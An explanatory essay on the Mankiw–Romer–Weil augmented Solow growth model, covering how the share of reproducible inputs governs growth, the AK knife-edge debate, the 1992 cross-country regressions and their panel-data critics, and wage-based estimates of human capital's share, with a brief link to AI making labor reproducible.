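# The Mankiw–Romer–Weil growth model and AI-driven growth through accumulation

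## The model, and why the share of reproducible inputs matters

The Mankiw–Romer–Weil model describes how investment in machines and skills determines a country's long-run income. Mankiw, Romer and Weil built it in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth* (1992) by adding human capital, meaning skills and education that investment can increase, to Robert Solow's 1956 growth model. Their cross-country estimates gave machines and skills a combined weight of about 0.6 in production.

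That weight is the reproducible share. An input is reproducible if an economy can make more of it by investing output. Factories are reproducible and, in this model, so are skills, but raw labor, meaning work apart from acquired skill, is not. Growth from accumulating reproducible inputs fades if the share is below one but can continue indefinitely if it is exactly one. Arguments that AI could speed up growth rely on this threshold, because machines able to do human work would make labor an input that investment can increase.

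### Solow's model

In the 1940s Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar treated output as proportional to the stock of capital. On that assumption, a country can permanently raise its growth rate by saving and investing more. Solow (1987) recalled in his Nobel lecture that this recipe "sounded implausible" to him. Solow (1956) also objected that the theory left economies balanced on a knife-edge. Nothing in it brought the growth of capital into line with the growth of the labor force, so even a small mismatch led to worsening unemployment or labor shortages.

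Solow's remedy relied on diminishing returns. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains the idea with laptops: handing out more of them makes people more productive at first, but eventually there is nobody left to use the next one. The model's usual form is

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. Economists call this kind of technology labor-augmenting, because a rise in A has the same effect as extra workers. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. At α = 1/3, doubling the capital stock while nothing else changes raises output by 26%. A second doubling takes twice as many new machines and again brings only 26%. If firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, α is also the share of national income that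 goes to the owners of capital, roughly one third in the United States.

The rest is bookkeeping. Write k for capital and y for output, each divided by AL, the number of "effective workers". Then

dk/dt = sy − (n + g + δ)k

Here s is the investment rate (the fraction of output that goes into new capital), n is the growth rate of the workforce, g is the growth rate of technology and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Investment raises k, while wear and growth in the number of effective workers, who have to share the machines, reduce it. In *The Growth of Nations*, Mankiw (1995) puts n at about 1%, g at 2% and δ at 3% for the United States, so annual investment must equal about 6% of the capital stock to keep k constant.

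The investment needed to keep k constant, 6% of k, rises in proportion to k, while output rises more slowly. Eventually investment is only just enough to keep k constant, and the economy is in its steady state. Income per person still grows there, at the rate g, but only because technology improves. A country that invests more will grow faster for a while, then return to growth at rate g with a higher level of income. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, describes the permanent effect as a shift in the level of the growth path that does not change its slope.

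### Adding human capital

The 1992 model gives skills a place of their own in production:

Y = K^α H^β (AL)^(1−α−β)

H is the stock of human capital and β is its exponent. The reproducible share is S = α + β, which leaves 1 − S for raw labor and the technology that augments it. With h for human capital per effective worker, the two stocks follow matching equations:

dk/dt = sₖy − (n + g + δ)k

dh/dt = sₕy − (n + g + δ)h

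where sₖ and sₕ are the fractions of output that the country invests in machines and in skills. These equations simplify a good deal. One unit of output can become a unit of consumption, machinery or skill, and skills wear out as fast as machines do. Robert Lucas had modeled the making of skills quite differently in 1988; Mankiw and colleagues thought the simpler assumption natural for a first look.

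Setting both equations to zero gives income per effective worker in the steady state:

y = sₖ^(α/(1−S)) × sₕ^(β/(1−S)) × (n + g + δ)^(−S/(1−S))

Each exponent has 1 − S in its denominator because higher output leads to more investment, which raises output again. Suppose something raises output by 1%. At unchanged investment rates, the country puts 1% more into machines and 1% more into skills, and in time those larger stocks raise output by a further S percent. That gain leads to another S² percent, and so on. For small changes, the total gain is 1/(1 − S) times the original, which is 1.5 times when S is 1/3, three times when S is 2/3, and twenty times when S is 0.95.

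### What the share controls

If a country doubles the fraction of output it invests in machines, the effect on its long-run income depends on the exponent on the investment rate. With α = 1/3 and no human capital, the exponent is one half and income rises by 41%. With α = β = 1/3, the exponent is one and income rises by 100%. The effect is larger with human capital because the country spends the same fraction of a larger output on education, which pays for more schooling. If it also doubled the fraction it spends on education, its income would quadruple.

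The capital share determines whether the model can account for the income gap between rich and poor countries, which is more than tenfold. *The Growth of Nations* compares countries whose saving rates differ by a factor of about four. The model predicts that this makes incomes differ by a factor of two if the capital share is one third, and by a factor of sixteen if it is two thirds.

The share also governs how long the adjustment takes. Near the steady state, the percentage gap between actual and steady-state income closes each year by a fraction of about

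(n + g + δ)(1 − S)

If n + g + δ = 0.06 and S is 1/3, the economy closes 4% of the gap to its steady state each year, and half the gap in about 17 years. If S is 2/3, it closes 2% a year, and half the gap takes about 35 years. When returns diminish more slowly, the steady state is further away and the economy closes a smaller share of the gap each year.

Long-run growth per person stays at g in both cases. This holds for any S below one, but it depends on describing technology as labor-augmenting. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work through a case in which technology multiplies the output of all inputs together and one input is in fixed supply. Capital then grows in step with output, so output growth equals technology growth plus S times output growth, which rearranges to

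growth = g_A / (1 − S)

where g_A is the growth rate of this all-purpose technology. If g_A is 1% a year, long-run growth is 1.5% at S = 1/3, 3% at S = 2/3 and 20% at S = 0.95. The contradiction is only apparent. For any given S the two descriptions are interchangeable, since raising A by some factor in the labor-augmenting version multiplies output by that factor to the power 1 − S. They come apart when S itself changes, because one holds constant the speed at which technology augments labor and the other holds constant the speed at which it raises output from given inputs. Anyone who argues that a higher share would, or would not, raise long-run growth has to say which of the two stays put.

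### When the share reaches one

At S = 1 the formula for steady-state income divides by zero. There is no steady state, and Mankiw and colleagues exclude the case from their main model by assumption. To see what happens instead, let K stand for all reproducible capital, skills included, and write

Y = AK

The letter A has changed its meaning here. Raw labor has dropped out, and A is now just the amount of output per unit of capital. Capital grows by what the economy invests, less what wears out:

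dK/dt = sAK − δK

Dividing by K gives capital's growth rate, sA − δ. Output is proportional to capital, so it grows at the same rate, and output per person grows at that rate minus n. A higher investment rate therefore raises growth permanently, as in the Harrod–Domar model.

Marvin Frankel showed in 1962 how such an economy could arise even though every firm in it faces diminishing returns. (Growth theorists long overlooked the paper; *Economies of Scale and Constant Returns to Capital* (2000) made the case for giving it wider recognition.) Aghion and Howitt (2008), in *The AK Model*, set out the argument in steps. Each firm's output depends on its own capital with the exponent α. Building capital also produces know-how that other firms can use, so productivity everywhere rises with the economy's total capital, in proportion to K^η. Adding up the firms, with a constant workforce, gives

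Y = AK^(α+η)

and capital grows at the rate sAK^(α+η−1) − δ. The sum α + η does the work of S. If it is below one, the growth rate falls as capital accumulates and eventually reaches zero. If it equals one, K disappears from the expression and growth is constant. If it is above one, a growing economy grows faster the more capital it has. With α at 1/3, constant growth requires η to be 2/3, which means that the benefit of new capital to everyone else must be twice the benefit to the firm that owns it.

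Human capital can also bring the share of reproducible inputs to one. When α + β = 1, physical and human capital settle into a fixed ratio and grow together, and the effect of investment on growth depends on how the share is divided between them. Mankiw and colleagues calculate that raising the physical investment rate by ten percentage points adds about 4 percentage points to annual growth if nearly all of the share belongs to physical capital, but about 1.2 points if physical capital accounts for 0.3 and human capital for 0.7.

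An AK economy's growth rate is the share of output it invests, times its output per unit of capital, minus the depreciation rate. Suppose the economy invests 25% of its output, each unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year, which is unremarkable. The economy could reach 30% a year by investing 50% of its output and getting 0.7 units of output from each unit of capital. Doubling the investment share alone would give 11.7%, and raising the output–capital ratio alone would give 12.5%.

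### What makes growth accelerate

Growth is accelerating when its rate keeps rising, so growth at a constant 3.3%, or a constant 30%, is not accelerating. Aghion and Howitt call growth at an ever-increasing rate "explosive", while Davidson uses that word for growth of world output above 30% a year, whether or not the rate is still rising. Growth can meet either definition without meeting the other.

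Growth accelerates in the AK model if A, output per unit of capital, keeps rising. If A rises by 2% a year in the 3.3% economy, output growth begins at 5.3%, the sum of the two rates. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is nearly 14%. After 70 years growth passes 30%. Growth can rise without limit in this model, although, as Davidson points out, output never becomes infinite at any finite date.

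The other way is a share above one, in which case output does become infinite at a finite date. Solow considered an economy in which output is proportional to K^1.05, so that 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output. He thought this departure from constant returns might be too small to detect in data. If net investment is a tenth of output and the capital stock is worth one year's output, the economy reaches infinite output in about 200 years. These assumptions are generous because they imply that capital grows at 10% a year from the start. With capital worth three years' output, the same formula gives 600 years. Solow used the example to show how much the result depends on the second decimal place of the exponent, and did not mean the date literally.

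### The knife-edge objection

Solow objected to building a theory of growth on the AK model because it requires the share of reproducible inputs to be exactly one. If the share is slightly lower, accumulation alone cannot sustain growth, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time. Solow saw no economic reason for the share to be exactly one, and wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to count on it. Davidson adds that capital in Frankel's model makes workers more productive both by giving them more equipment and by spreading know-how, and there is no evident reason why these two effects should add up to exactly constant returns. Oddly, hiring more workers adds nothing to output in the version of the model he examines.

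Knowledge is the best candidate for a form of capital with constant returns by its nature, according to *The Growth of Nations*, because discoveries build on earlier discoveries. Human capital is a weaker candidate. The paper likens knowledge to the quality of a society's textbooks and human capital to the time people have spent reading them, and reading time probably runs into diminishing returns. This is a reason to doubt that schooling, the 1992 model's only addition, could bring S to 1.

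There is a good reply to Solow, though it answers a narrower question than he asked. *The Growth of Nations* treats the AK model as the limiting case of the ordinary model, where convergence is so slow that it never happens. An economy whose share of reproducible inputs, S, is close to one therefore behaves for a long time much as it would if S were exactly one. At S = 0.95, with n + g + δ = 0.06, half the gap to the steady state takes about 230 years to close. The table shows what happens when a country doubles all its investment rates at once, starting from a point where investment equals 6% of the capital stock.

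| Reproducible share | Time to close half the gap | Extra annual growth at first | Extra annual growth after 50 years | Eventual level of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 17 years | 2.0 points | 0.1 points | 1.4 times |
| 2/3 | 35 years | 4.0 points | 0.9 points | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 58 years | 4.8 points | 1.8 points | 16 times |
| 0.95 | 231 years | 5.7 points | 4.3 points | about 520,000 times |
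| 1 | never | 6.0 points | 6.0 points | no limit |

The figure of 520,000 is not credible, but whether the share of reproducible inputs is 0.95 or 1 matters little for the next fifty years.

The resemblance weakens over longer periods. If only the share changes in the 3.3% economy, which has no growth in technology or the workforce, then after fifty years capital is growing at 2.7% a year with S at 0.95 and at 4.1% with S at 1.05. After a century the rates are 2.3% and 5.3%. So the knife-edge is a serious problem for a theory that has to explain permanent growth at a steady rate, which is what Solow was criticizing, but a much smaller one for a forecast over a few decades.

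The reply also works only for shares close to one. At two thirds, the round number people often use for the 1992 estimate, more than three quarters of the extra growth disappears within fifty years.

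## The 1992 cross-country estimates and their statistical critics

The two-thirds figure is rounded from the results of regressions on national income data. Mankiw and colleagues used comparable national accounts that Robert Summers and Alan Heston had assembled for almost every country outside the centrally planned economies. They tested how well investment and population growth between 1960 and 1985 explained differences in income in 1985, and worked out the production function exponents that the results implied.

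### The first regressions

Income here is GDP per working-age person in 1985. The investment rate is the average share of GDP that went to public and private investment over the 25 years, and n is the growth rate of the population aged 15 to 64. Mankiw and colleagues had no data to estimate depreciation separately for each country, so they set g + δ at 0.05 for all of them.

Mankiw, Romer and Weil used three samples. The largest has 98 countries and leaves out the oil producers, whose GDP comes mostly from extracting an existing resource. The second has 75 countries and also leaves out those with very poor data or fewer than a million people. The third has 22 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where the data are good but incomes and investment rates vary much less.

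Taking logarithms of the steady-state formula gives a straight line that a regression can fit. Without human capital it is

ln(income per person) = constant + α/(1 − α) × [ln s − ln(n + g + δ)]

If α is 1/3, the slope should be 0.5. In the 75-country sample it was 1.43, which implies an α of 1.43/2.43, or 0.59, with a standard error of only 0.02. That is well above capital's share of income, so Mankiw and colleagues concluded that the model without human capital was wrong about the size of the effect. The model did fit well, with an adjusted R² (roughly the fraction of the variation in log income that the regression accounts for) of 0.59. But much of that fit depended on the implausibly high α, since the adjusted R² fell to 0.28 when α was held at 1/3.

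### Adding schooling

Mankiw, Romer and Weil measured investment in skills with a variable called SCHOOL, roughly the percentage of the working-age population in secondary school. The regression now has two slopes, α/(1 − S) for investment in machines and β/(1 − S) for schooling, where S = α + β. In the 75-country sample, the slopes were 0.71 and 0.74. Their sum, 1.45, equals S/(1 − S), so S is 0.59. Multiplying each slope by 1 − S gives an α of 0.29 and a β of 0.30.

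| Sample | α without schooling | α with schooling | β | Sum, S | Adjusted R² with schooling | S from the growth regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 countries | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 75 countries | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 22 OECD countries | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

The last column comes from regressions of growth between 1960 and 1985 that include 1960 income as a variable. These regressions do not assume that countries had reached their steady states by 1985. The estimated weight on physical capital is higher (0.38 to 0.48) and the weight on human capital is lower (0.23 in every sample). "Two-thirds" is therefore a round number within the range of the estimates. It comes from the paper's conclusion, where Mankiw and colleagues offer K^(1/3)H^(1/3)L^(1/3) as one production function consistent with their results.

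The OECD estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence, since the standard error on α, 0.15, is larger than the estimate. Mankiw and colleagues suspected that many of these countries were still recovering from the Second World War. If an economy closes 2% of the gap to its steady state each year, almost half of a gap that existed in 1945 would remain in 1985.

The coefficient on population growth gives another estimate of the share, because it should equal −S/(1 − S). When the regression leaves this coefficient free, it is −1.73 in the 98-country sample (S = 0.63) and −1.50 in the 75-country sample (S = 0.60), with standard errors of about 0.4. Two standard errors either way give a range for S of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. A share of 0.8 would need a coefficient of −4, and a share of 0.95 would need −19, so if the regression is sound, the share is well below one.

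### Why the regression without schooling gives the same total

The regression without schooling gives an α of 0.59, which equals S, the sum of α and β in the regression with schooling. The two would match if countries that invest 10% more in machines also invest 10% more in skills. The two investment terms in the longer equation would then combine into one, with a slope of α/(1 − S) + β/(1 − S), or S/(1 − S). This is the slope in the original model with S in place of α, so a regression that omits human capital would attribute the effects of both kinds of capital to machines.

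If the two investment rates were unrelated, the slope would be α/(1 − S), or 0.71, and the apparent capital exponent would be 0.41. The actual slope of 1.43 implies that schooling and investment, each measured relative to n + g + δ, rose almost one for one across the 75 countries. Schooling could rise this steeply with investment, even though the correlation between SCHOOL and the investment rate was only 0.59, because schooling varied far more than investment did. In the 98-country sample, investment ranged from about 4% of GDP in Uganda to 37% in Finland, a factor of nine, while SCHOOL ranged from 0.4% in several African countries to 11.9% in the United States, a factor of thirty.

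### The argument against constant returns

Mankiw and colleagues presented their estimates as a defense of diminishing returns. Many economists had turned to endogenous-growth models, which try to explain long-run growth instead of taking technical progress as given and often assume that S is one. They did so partly because poor countries were not catching up. In the two larger samples, countries that were poor in 1960 grew no faster on average over the next 25 years than rich ones.

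Solow's model does not predict that poor countries should grow faster than rich ones, because each country approaches its own steady state. After allowing for differences in investment, schooling and population growth, Mankiw and colleagues found that poorer countries did grow faster. Countries closed between 1.6% and 2.1% of the gap to their steady states each year, close to the 2% that the model predicts when S, the combined income share of physical and human capital, is 2/3. In a one-sector AK model, initial income should have no effect on growth.

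Rates of profit supported the same conclusion. If capital earns what it adds to output, its return is its share of income divided by the capital–output ratio. The income share is about the same everywhere, but the capital–output ratio was near one in countries that saved little and near three in countries that saved a lot. The return to capital was therefore about three times as high in the low-saving countries. If there were constant returns to capital, its return should not vary with a country's level of development. Mankiw and colleagues still allowed that endogenous-growth models might explain worldwide technical progress, which their own model takes as given.

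### The assumption about technology

These estimates depend on the assumption that differences in countries' initial level of technology, which the regressions do not measure, are unrelated to investment and population growth. In this model, the technology term also covers natural resources, climate and institutions. Mankiw and colleagues argued that the assumption is also part of standard growth models, and that in some models where people choose how much to save, a permanently higher level of technology leaves the saving rate unchanged.

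Islam (1995), in *Growth Empirics*, was not convinced that saving and family size would be independent of the technology term if that term includes institutions. Secure property rights, for example, could make a country more productive and also encourage investment. The regression would then attribute to investment income that came from better institutions.

The error could be large. Suppose capital's true share of income is 1/3 and human capital plays no part, so the slope on investment should be 0.5. If countries with a 1% higher investment rate also have technology that is 0.93% better, the estimated slope will be 1.43, which would wrongly imply a capital share of 0.59. If the technology difference is only half as large, the same estimated slope implies a true share of 0.49.

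Mankiw and colleagues checked for serious bias by comparing the estimated α with capital's share of income. Such a bias should push α away from that share, but with schooling in the regression α was close to it, at about one third. I find no comparable check on β in the regression itself.

 Technology that improves along with schooling would inflate β and could leave α looking right.

The growth regressions have a related weakness, which Mankiw and colleagues acknowledged. A country with good institutions is likely to have been rich in 1960 and to have stayed rich. If a regression omits institutions, that country's continued lead counts as evidence of slow convergence, which in this model implies a high S.

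### Panel estimates of convergence

Islam's remedy was to split 1960–1985 into five-year spans, which gives five observations per country, enough to estimate a separate constant for each one. This constant, called a fixed effect, absorbs whatever stays the same about a country, including institutions that nobody can measure. The other estimates then depend on changes within countries over time.

Splitting up the period made little difference by itself. Without fixed effects, Islam found convergence of 0.6% a year and a capital exponent of 0.83 in the largest sample. Adding them raised convergence to 4.7% a year and lowered the exponent to 0.44. In the OECD sample, convergence with fixed effects was 9.3% a year and the exponent was 0.20. The fixed effects implied that the level of technology in Hong Kong, the highest-ranked economy, was about forty times that in Somalia, the lowest.

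Caselli, Esquivel and Lefort (1996), in *Reopening the Convergence Debate*, addressed a further problem, that investment and population growth may themselves respond to economic growth. They compared changes between successive five-year periods, which removes the effect of anything fixed about a country. They then used earlier values of income, investment and population growth to predict the later changes, so that a current boom could not cause the investment that seemed to explain it. For the model without human capital, the estimated convergence rate rose to about 13% a year. Roughly half of the increase over the 1992 method came from allowing for country effects and half from using earlier values as predictors.

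| Estimate, largest sample | Convergence per year | Physical capital exponent | Human capital exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mankiw and colleagues, with schooling | 1.6% | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Islam, fixed effects | 4.7% | 0.44 | not included |
| Islam, fixed effects and schooling | 3.8% | 0.52 | −0.20 |
| Caselli and colleagues | 13.5% | 0.10 | not included |
| Caselli and colleagues, with schooling | 6.8% | 0.49 | −0.26 |

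Rearranging the convergence formula gives the share that these speeds imply:

S = 1 − (convergence rate)/(n + g + δ)

With n + g + δ at 0.06, convergence at 5% a year implies a capital share of only 0.17. The implied share is zero at 6% and negative at any faster rate. Diminishing returns in a closed economy therefore cannot explain the fastest of these estimates. Caselli and colleagues note that their own figures for the model without human capital would together require population to grow at 10% a year.

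They concluded that both versions of the model were wrong, and preferred one in which countries can borrow abroad. Foreign capital speeds up convergence, so the formula above no longer applies, but a high share still means slow convergence. In the version they discuss, a share of 75% gives a rate of 1.5% to 3% a year, while a rate of 10% implies a share of about 30%. On this reading, physical capital is the only reproducible input that matters, and S is about one third.

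### Problems with the panel estimates

The panel studies give good reason to doubt the independence assumption, but their estimates of the share are not reliable enough to replace the 1992 figure. The clearest sign of this is their negative exponents on human capital, which imply that a more skilled workforce produces less. Islam suggested that measured schooling had risen in many poor countries without much improvement in skills. If so, changes in schooling within a country would reveal little about what skills contribute to output. Differences between countries might reveal more, but the fixed effects absorb the lasting differences, and Islam found that the estimated fixed effects were closely related to human capital. The method may therefore attribute some of the contribution of skills to technology.

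Fixed effects also exaggerate convergence when there are only a few observations per country. If incomes wandered at random, with no tendency to return to any particular level, a regression with many countries and five observations for each would still show half of any gap disappearing every five years, or convergence at 14% a year. This happens because each country's average includes its later incomes, so a country that starts above its average must later fall below it. The bias in real data depends on details that this example leaves out. Islam knew of the problem, tested the estimator on simulated data resembling the real data, and found that it performed well.

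The method of Caselli and colleagues avoids that bias, but it relies on past incomes to predict later changes. When incomes are very persistent, they predict those changes poorly and the estimates become unreliable. McQuinn and Whelan, in *Conditional Convergence Revisited*, cite 2001 work by Bond, Hoeffler and Temple on upward biases in panel studies, and propose a way to estimate convergence without dealing with country effects. The estimates of Caselli and colleagues are also imprecise. Their capital exponent of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.15, so one third is within two standard errors of the estimate, but two thirds is not.

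Recoveries from recessions could also be mistaken for convergence, because they happen within a few years and have nothing to do with diminishing returns. Caselli and colleagues thought this unlikely, because their statistical tests found no sign of it and a simple regression on the same five-year periods still gave slow convergence. The regression is weaker evidence than the tests. Without country effects, large and lasting differences between countries account for most of the variation in the data, and recessions account for very little. Country effects remove those differences, so recessions make up more of the variation that remains.

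### Later data and rival explanations

The 1992 estimate of the combined share of physical and human capital holds up well with newer data. With the period extended to 1995, the same regression gives a sum of 0.57 for 90 countries, 0.60 for 72 and 0.53 for 21 OECD members. The split between physical and human capital is less stable, and the OECD estimate of α falls to 0.04. Canarella and Pollard, in *The Augmented SOLOW Model And The OECD Sample*, found that a revised edition of the income data significantly improved the model's ability to explain differences among OECD countries. These results show that the correlations were not peculiar to one dataset. They do not support the independence assumption, because if technology is correlated with investment, the estimates will be biased even with better data.

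A good fit also does not show that Solow's account of technology is right. In any model where capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, the capital–output ratio settles at the investment rate divided by the sum of output growth and depreciation. Substituting that ratio into the production function gives an equation much like the 1992 one, whatever makes technology grow.

Productivity data raise the same doubt. Between 1965 and 1995, productivity, meaning output beyond what capital and labor account for, grew faster in countries that invested more. Solow's model does not predict this. If better technology attracts investment, the 1992 regressions overstate capital's share. If investment spreads know-how, as in Frankel's model, capital contributes more than its owners earn, so a share based on their earnings is too low.

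Charles Jones offered a different explanation of the schooling result in 1996. In his model, people go to school to learn to use technologies that already exist elsewhere, and countries with more schooling end up closer to the world frontier. Long-run income again depends on investment, population growth and schooling, so the regression looks similar, but the coefficient on schooling now measures how much education helps a country adopt technology. Physical capital is the only input that the economy builds by investing output. The correlation between schooling and income is therefore consistent with a share of one third for such inputs, as well as with the two thirds it supports in the 1992 model.

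## Evidence from wages, schooling and income shares

Income shares are a second way to estimate the exponents, if each input's share of income equals its exponent. Capital's share implies an α of about one third, but labor's share is not enough to determine β, because wages include both a return to skill and payment for raw labor.

### The minimum-wage calculation

Mankiw and colleagues separated the return to skill from the return to raw labor by treating the US minimum wage as roughly the pay of someone with no human capital. The minimum wage had averaged about 30% to 50% of the average manufacturing wage. Suppose the average wage is $20 an hour and the minimum is $8. The average worker also supplies raw labor worth $8, so the other $12, or 60% of the wage, is a return to skill. A minimum wage of 30% to 50% of the average implies that skill earns 50% to 70% of labor income. Labor receives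 about two thirds of national income, so human capital's share, β, is between 0.33 and 0.47. Adding one third for physical capital gives a combined share, S, of 0.67 to 0.80. The regression estimates of β, 0.23 to 0.37, are mostly below the range implied by wages.

John Kendrick's estimate, which Mankiw and colleagues cite, also supports a large β. He calculated that human capital made up more than half of the US capital stock in 1969. If human and physical capital earn the same rate of return, β must be larger than α.

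The minimum-wage calculation could be wrong in either direction. Most American minimum-wage workers can read and have spent years in school, so part of their pay is a return to skill, and the estimate of β is too low. But some of what other workers earn above the minimum comes from talent, seniority or union membership, so counting all pay above the minimum as a return to investment makes the estimate too high. The minimum wage is also set by law. If average pay doubled from $20 to $40 and Congress left the minimum at $8, skill's apparent share of wages would rise from 60% to 80% with no change in production methods.

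### What a year of schooling adds

Labor economists measure the return to schooling by comparing the earnings of people with different amounts of schooling. Hall and Jones (1999), in *Why Do Some Countries Produce So Much More Output per Worker*, relied on a survey of such studies and assumed that each of the first four years of schooling raises a worker's productivity by 13.4%, each of the next four by 10.1%, and each later year by 6.8%. These are the average returns for sub-Saharan Africa, the world and the OECD, respectively.

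On these figures, which are differences in logarithms, twelve years of schooling multiply earnings by about 3.4. Raw labor then accounts for 30% of the worker's pay and skill for 70%, the top of the minimum-wage range. For a worker with four years of schooling, skill accounts for 41%. Earnings studies therefore support a high β for countries with educated workforces but suggest a lower β elsewhere. The 1992 model, however, uses the same β for every country.

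A more serious conflict with the 1992 results is that earnings studies imply a smaller effect of schooling on income differences between countries. Suppose one country has ten times the SCHOOL figure of another, with the same investment rate and population growth. The coefficient on SCHOOL in the 98-country sample is 0.67, so the first country should be 10^0.67, or 4.7, times as rich. If we instead assume that its workers have eight more years of schooling and that each year adds 10% to earnings, it should be only e^0.8, or 2.2, times as rich. Eight years is a realistic difference, since average schooling in Hall and Jones's data was 8.1 years higher in the five richest countries than in the five poorest.

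Part of the discrepancy comes from SCHOOL, which leaves out primary schools and universities. For example, two countries might each have six grades of primary school and six of secondary. If 90% of children in the first country attend primary school and 10% attend secondary school, the average child there gets 6 years of schooling. If the figures in the second country are 100% and 90%, the average is 11.4 years. Secondary enrollment is nine times as high in the second country, but average schooling is less than twice as high.

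The model also assumes that a unit of output invested in education produces the same amount of human capital in every country. If one country is 35 times as rich as another and both spend the same fraction of income on education, each worker in the richer country would then have 35 times as much human capital. The thirtyfold range in SCHOOL adds to these differences. Hall and Jones report a calculation, suggested by the model's co-creator David Romer, in which human capital per worker varies by a factor of more than 1,200 across the 1992 sample. They thought this factor might be much higher than is reasonable.

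The cost of education helps explain why the Mankiw–Romer–Weil estimate of human capital's contribution to output is too high. By Kendrick's estimate, students' forgone earnings made up $92 billion of the $192 billion that Americans invested in education and training in 1969. An hour of a student's time costs far more in a rich country than in a poor one, but the student does not learn proportionately more in that hour.

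In *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics* (1997), Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare remeasured human capital using primary and university enrollment as well as secondary. The fraction of income variation they attributed to physical and human capital fell from 78% to 40%. Their method credits half of the variation shared by capital and productivity to each.

### Dividing the income gap between inputs and productivity

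This kind of calculation is called development accounting. It measures each country's inputs, assigns them weights, and attributes whatever income difference remains to productivity. Hall and Jones applied it to 127 countries in 1988, using the production function

Y = K^α (AhL)^(1−α)

where h is skill per worker, calculated from years of schooling, and α is one third. Output per worker in the five richest countries was 31.7 times that in the five poorest. Physical capital contributed a factor of 1.8, schooling 2.2 and productivity 8.3. If productivity had been the same everywhere, the gap would have been only about fourfold. China's output per worker was 6% of the American level, but its capital and schooling alone would have put it above 50%.

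Physical capital explains little because investment rates in the richest countries were only 2.9 times those in the poorest. With α at one third, that difference raises income by a factor of 1.7, the square root of 2.9. In the 1992 model, with α and β both at one third, it would raise income by the full factor of 2.9. Hall and Jones also found a correlation of 0.52 between the logarithms of productivity and human capital, which is evidence against the 1992 assumption that technology is unrelated to investment in skills. However, they calculated productivity as a remainder, so it also includes anything they did not measure, such as the quality of schools and training at work.

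Schooling explains less in these results because Hall and Jones find much smaller differences in skill between countries, not because the exponent on skills is small. That exponent is two thirds in their equation, larger than any of the 1992 estimates of β. The exponents on physical capital and skill per worker add up to one, so doubling both would double output.

This does not make it an AK economy, because investment cannot keep doubling skill per worker. If each additional year of schooling raises income by 10%, raising income per person by 2% annually through education alone would require one more year of average schooling every five years. After a century, people would spend twenty more years in school. An exponent on skills contributes to sustained growth only to the extent that investment can keep increasing skills, and the 1992 model assumes that it can.

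### Could wages understate what schooling contributes?

Breton (2013), in *Were Mankiw, Romer, and Weil Right?*, defends the 1992 model by arguing that only part of what schooling adds to output reaches the people with the schooling. The rest goes to the owners of physical capital and to raw labor, because capital and raw labor become more productive alongside skilled workers. Breton estimated the human capital that 36 countries had built up by 1990 through investment in schooling. The model's estimate of workers' return on schooling was consistent with the returns found in earnings studies.

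The indirect effects would have to be large. Breton (2014), in *Schooling and Economic Growth*, estimates that one more year of average schooling raises national income by about 10% directly and a further 19% indirectly. At a combined 29% for each year of schooling, eight more years would make a country almost eight times as rich, compared with 2.2 times from the direct effect on earnings.

Breton's result shows that a large national effect of schooling is compatible with modest returns in wages. It is weaker evidence that the indirect effect exists. Earnings studies can confirm the 10%, but the 19% can only be estimated by comparing countries, and those comparisons are open to the same doubts about technology and institutions as the 1992 regressions. Hall and Jones left such spillovers out of their accounting because they saw "little compelling evidence" for them.

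### Are skilled workers just more of the same labor?

Hall and Jones treat a worker with twelve years of schooling as equivalent to 3.4 workers with none. Taken literally, this means that enough untrained people could replace a surgeon. Benjamin Jones (2014), in *The Human Capital Stock*, drops this assumption and reaches a very different estimate of how much human capital matters.

If skilled and unskilled workers are imperfect substitutes, a country with many skilled workers should pay them a smaller premium. Rich countries have far more skilled workers for each unskilled one, yet the premium is not nearly as small as the difference in numbers would suggest. Something must therefore make their skilled workers much more productive, relative to unskilled workers, than those in poor countries. If the premium is the same in two countries, the difference in relative productivity is

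(difference in relative numbers)^(1/(ε−1))

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. Suppose the rich country has ten times as many skilled workers per unskilled worker. With ε at 2, its skilled workers must be ten times as productive, relative to its unskilled workers, as those in the poor country. With ε at 1.5, they must be a hundred times as productive.

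Jones's preferred explanation is that skilled workers in rich countries have acquired more advanced and specialized knowledge. This knowledge counts as human capital, which can then account for most or all of the income gap. Francesco Caselli and Antonio Ciccone (2019), in a comment on the paper, objected that the difference could as well come from technology and institutions that favor skilled workers. An engineer may produce more in a rich country because of its laboratories, software and suppliers. If so, human capital again explains only a modest part of the gap.

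The two sides can agree on the wage data and still disagree about the conclusion, because a wage premium reflects both a worker's skill and how useful that skill is in a particular economy. Migrants' earnings could help separate these effects, since migrants take their skills with them but leave the local technology behind. The dispute is about how far investment in skills could close the income gap between countries, and it does not change the share of income that skilled workers receive within a country.

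### Separating reproducible from non-reproducible income

Sturgill (2009), in *Cross-country Variation in Factor Shares and its Implications for Development Accounting*, estimated these fractions of income directly. The usual capital share includes income from land, oil and minerals, which investment cannot reproduce. Sturgill divided this share between physical and natural capital in proportion to World Bank estimates of their value in 2000. To divide labor income between raw labor and human capital, he used the hourly pay of entry-level McDonald's workers, whose duties are nearly identical across countries. He multiplied that wage by the total hours worked in a country to find what labor would have received if everyone had earned that wage, and counted the rest of labor income as a return to human capital.

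For the United States, this gave shares of 0.218 for physical capital and 0.508 for human capital, so the reproducible share was 0.73. The table shows the eight countries for which Sturgill had all the necessary data.

| Country, 2000 | Physical capital | Human capital | Reproducible share | Natural capital | Raw labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| United States | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
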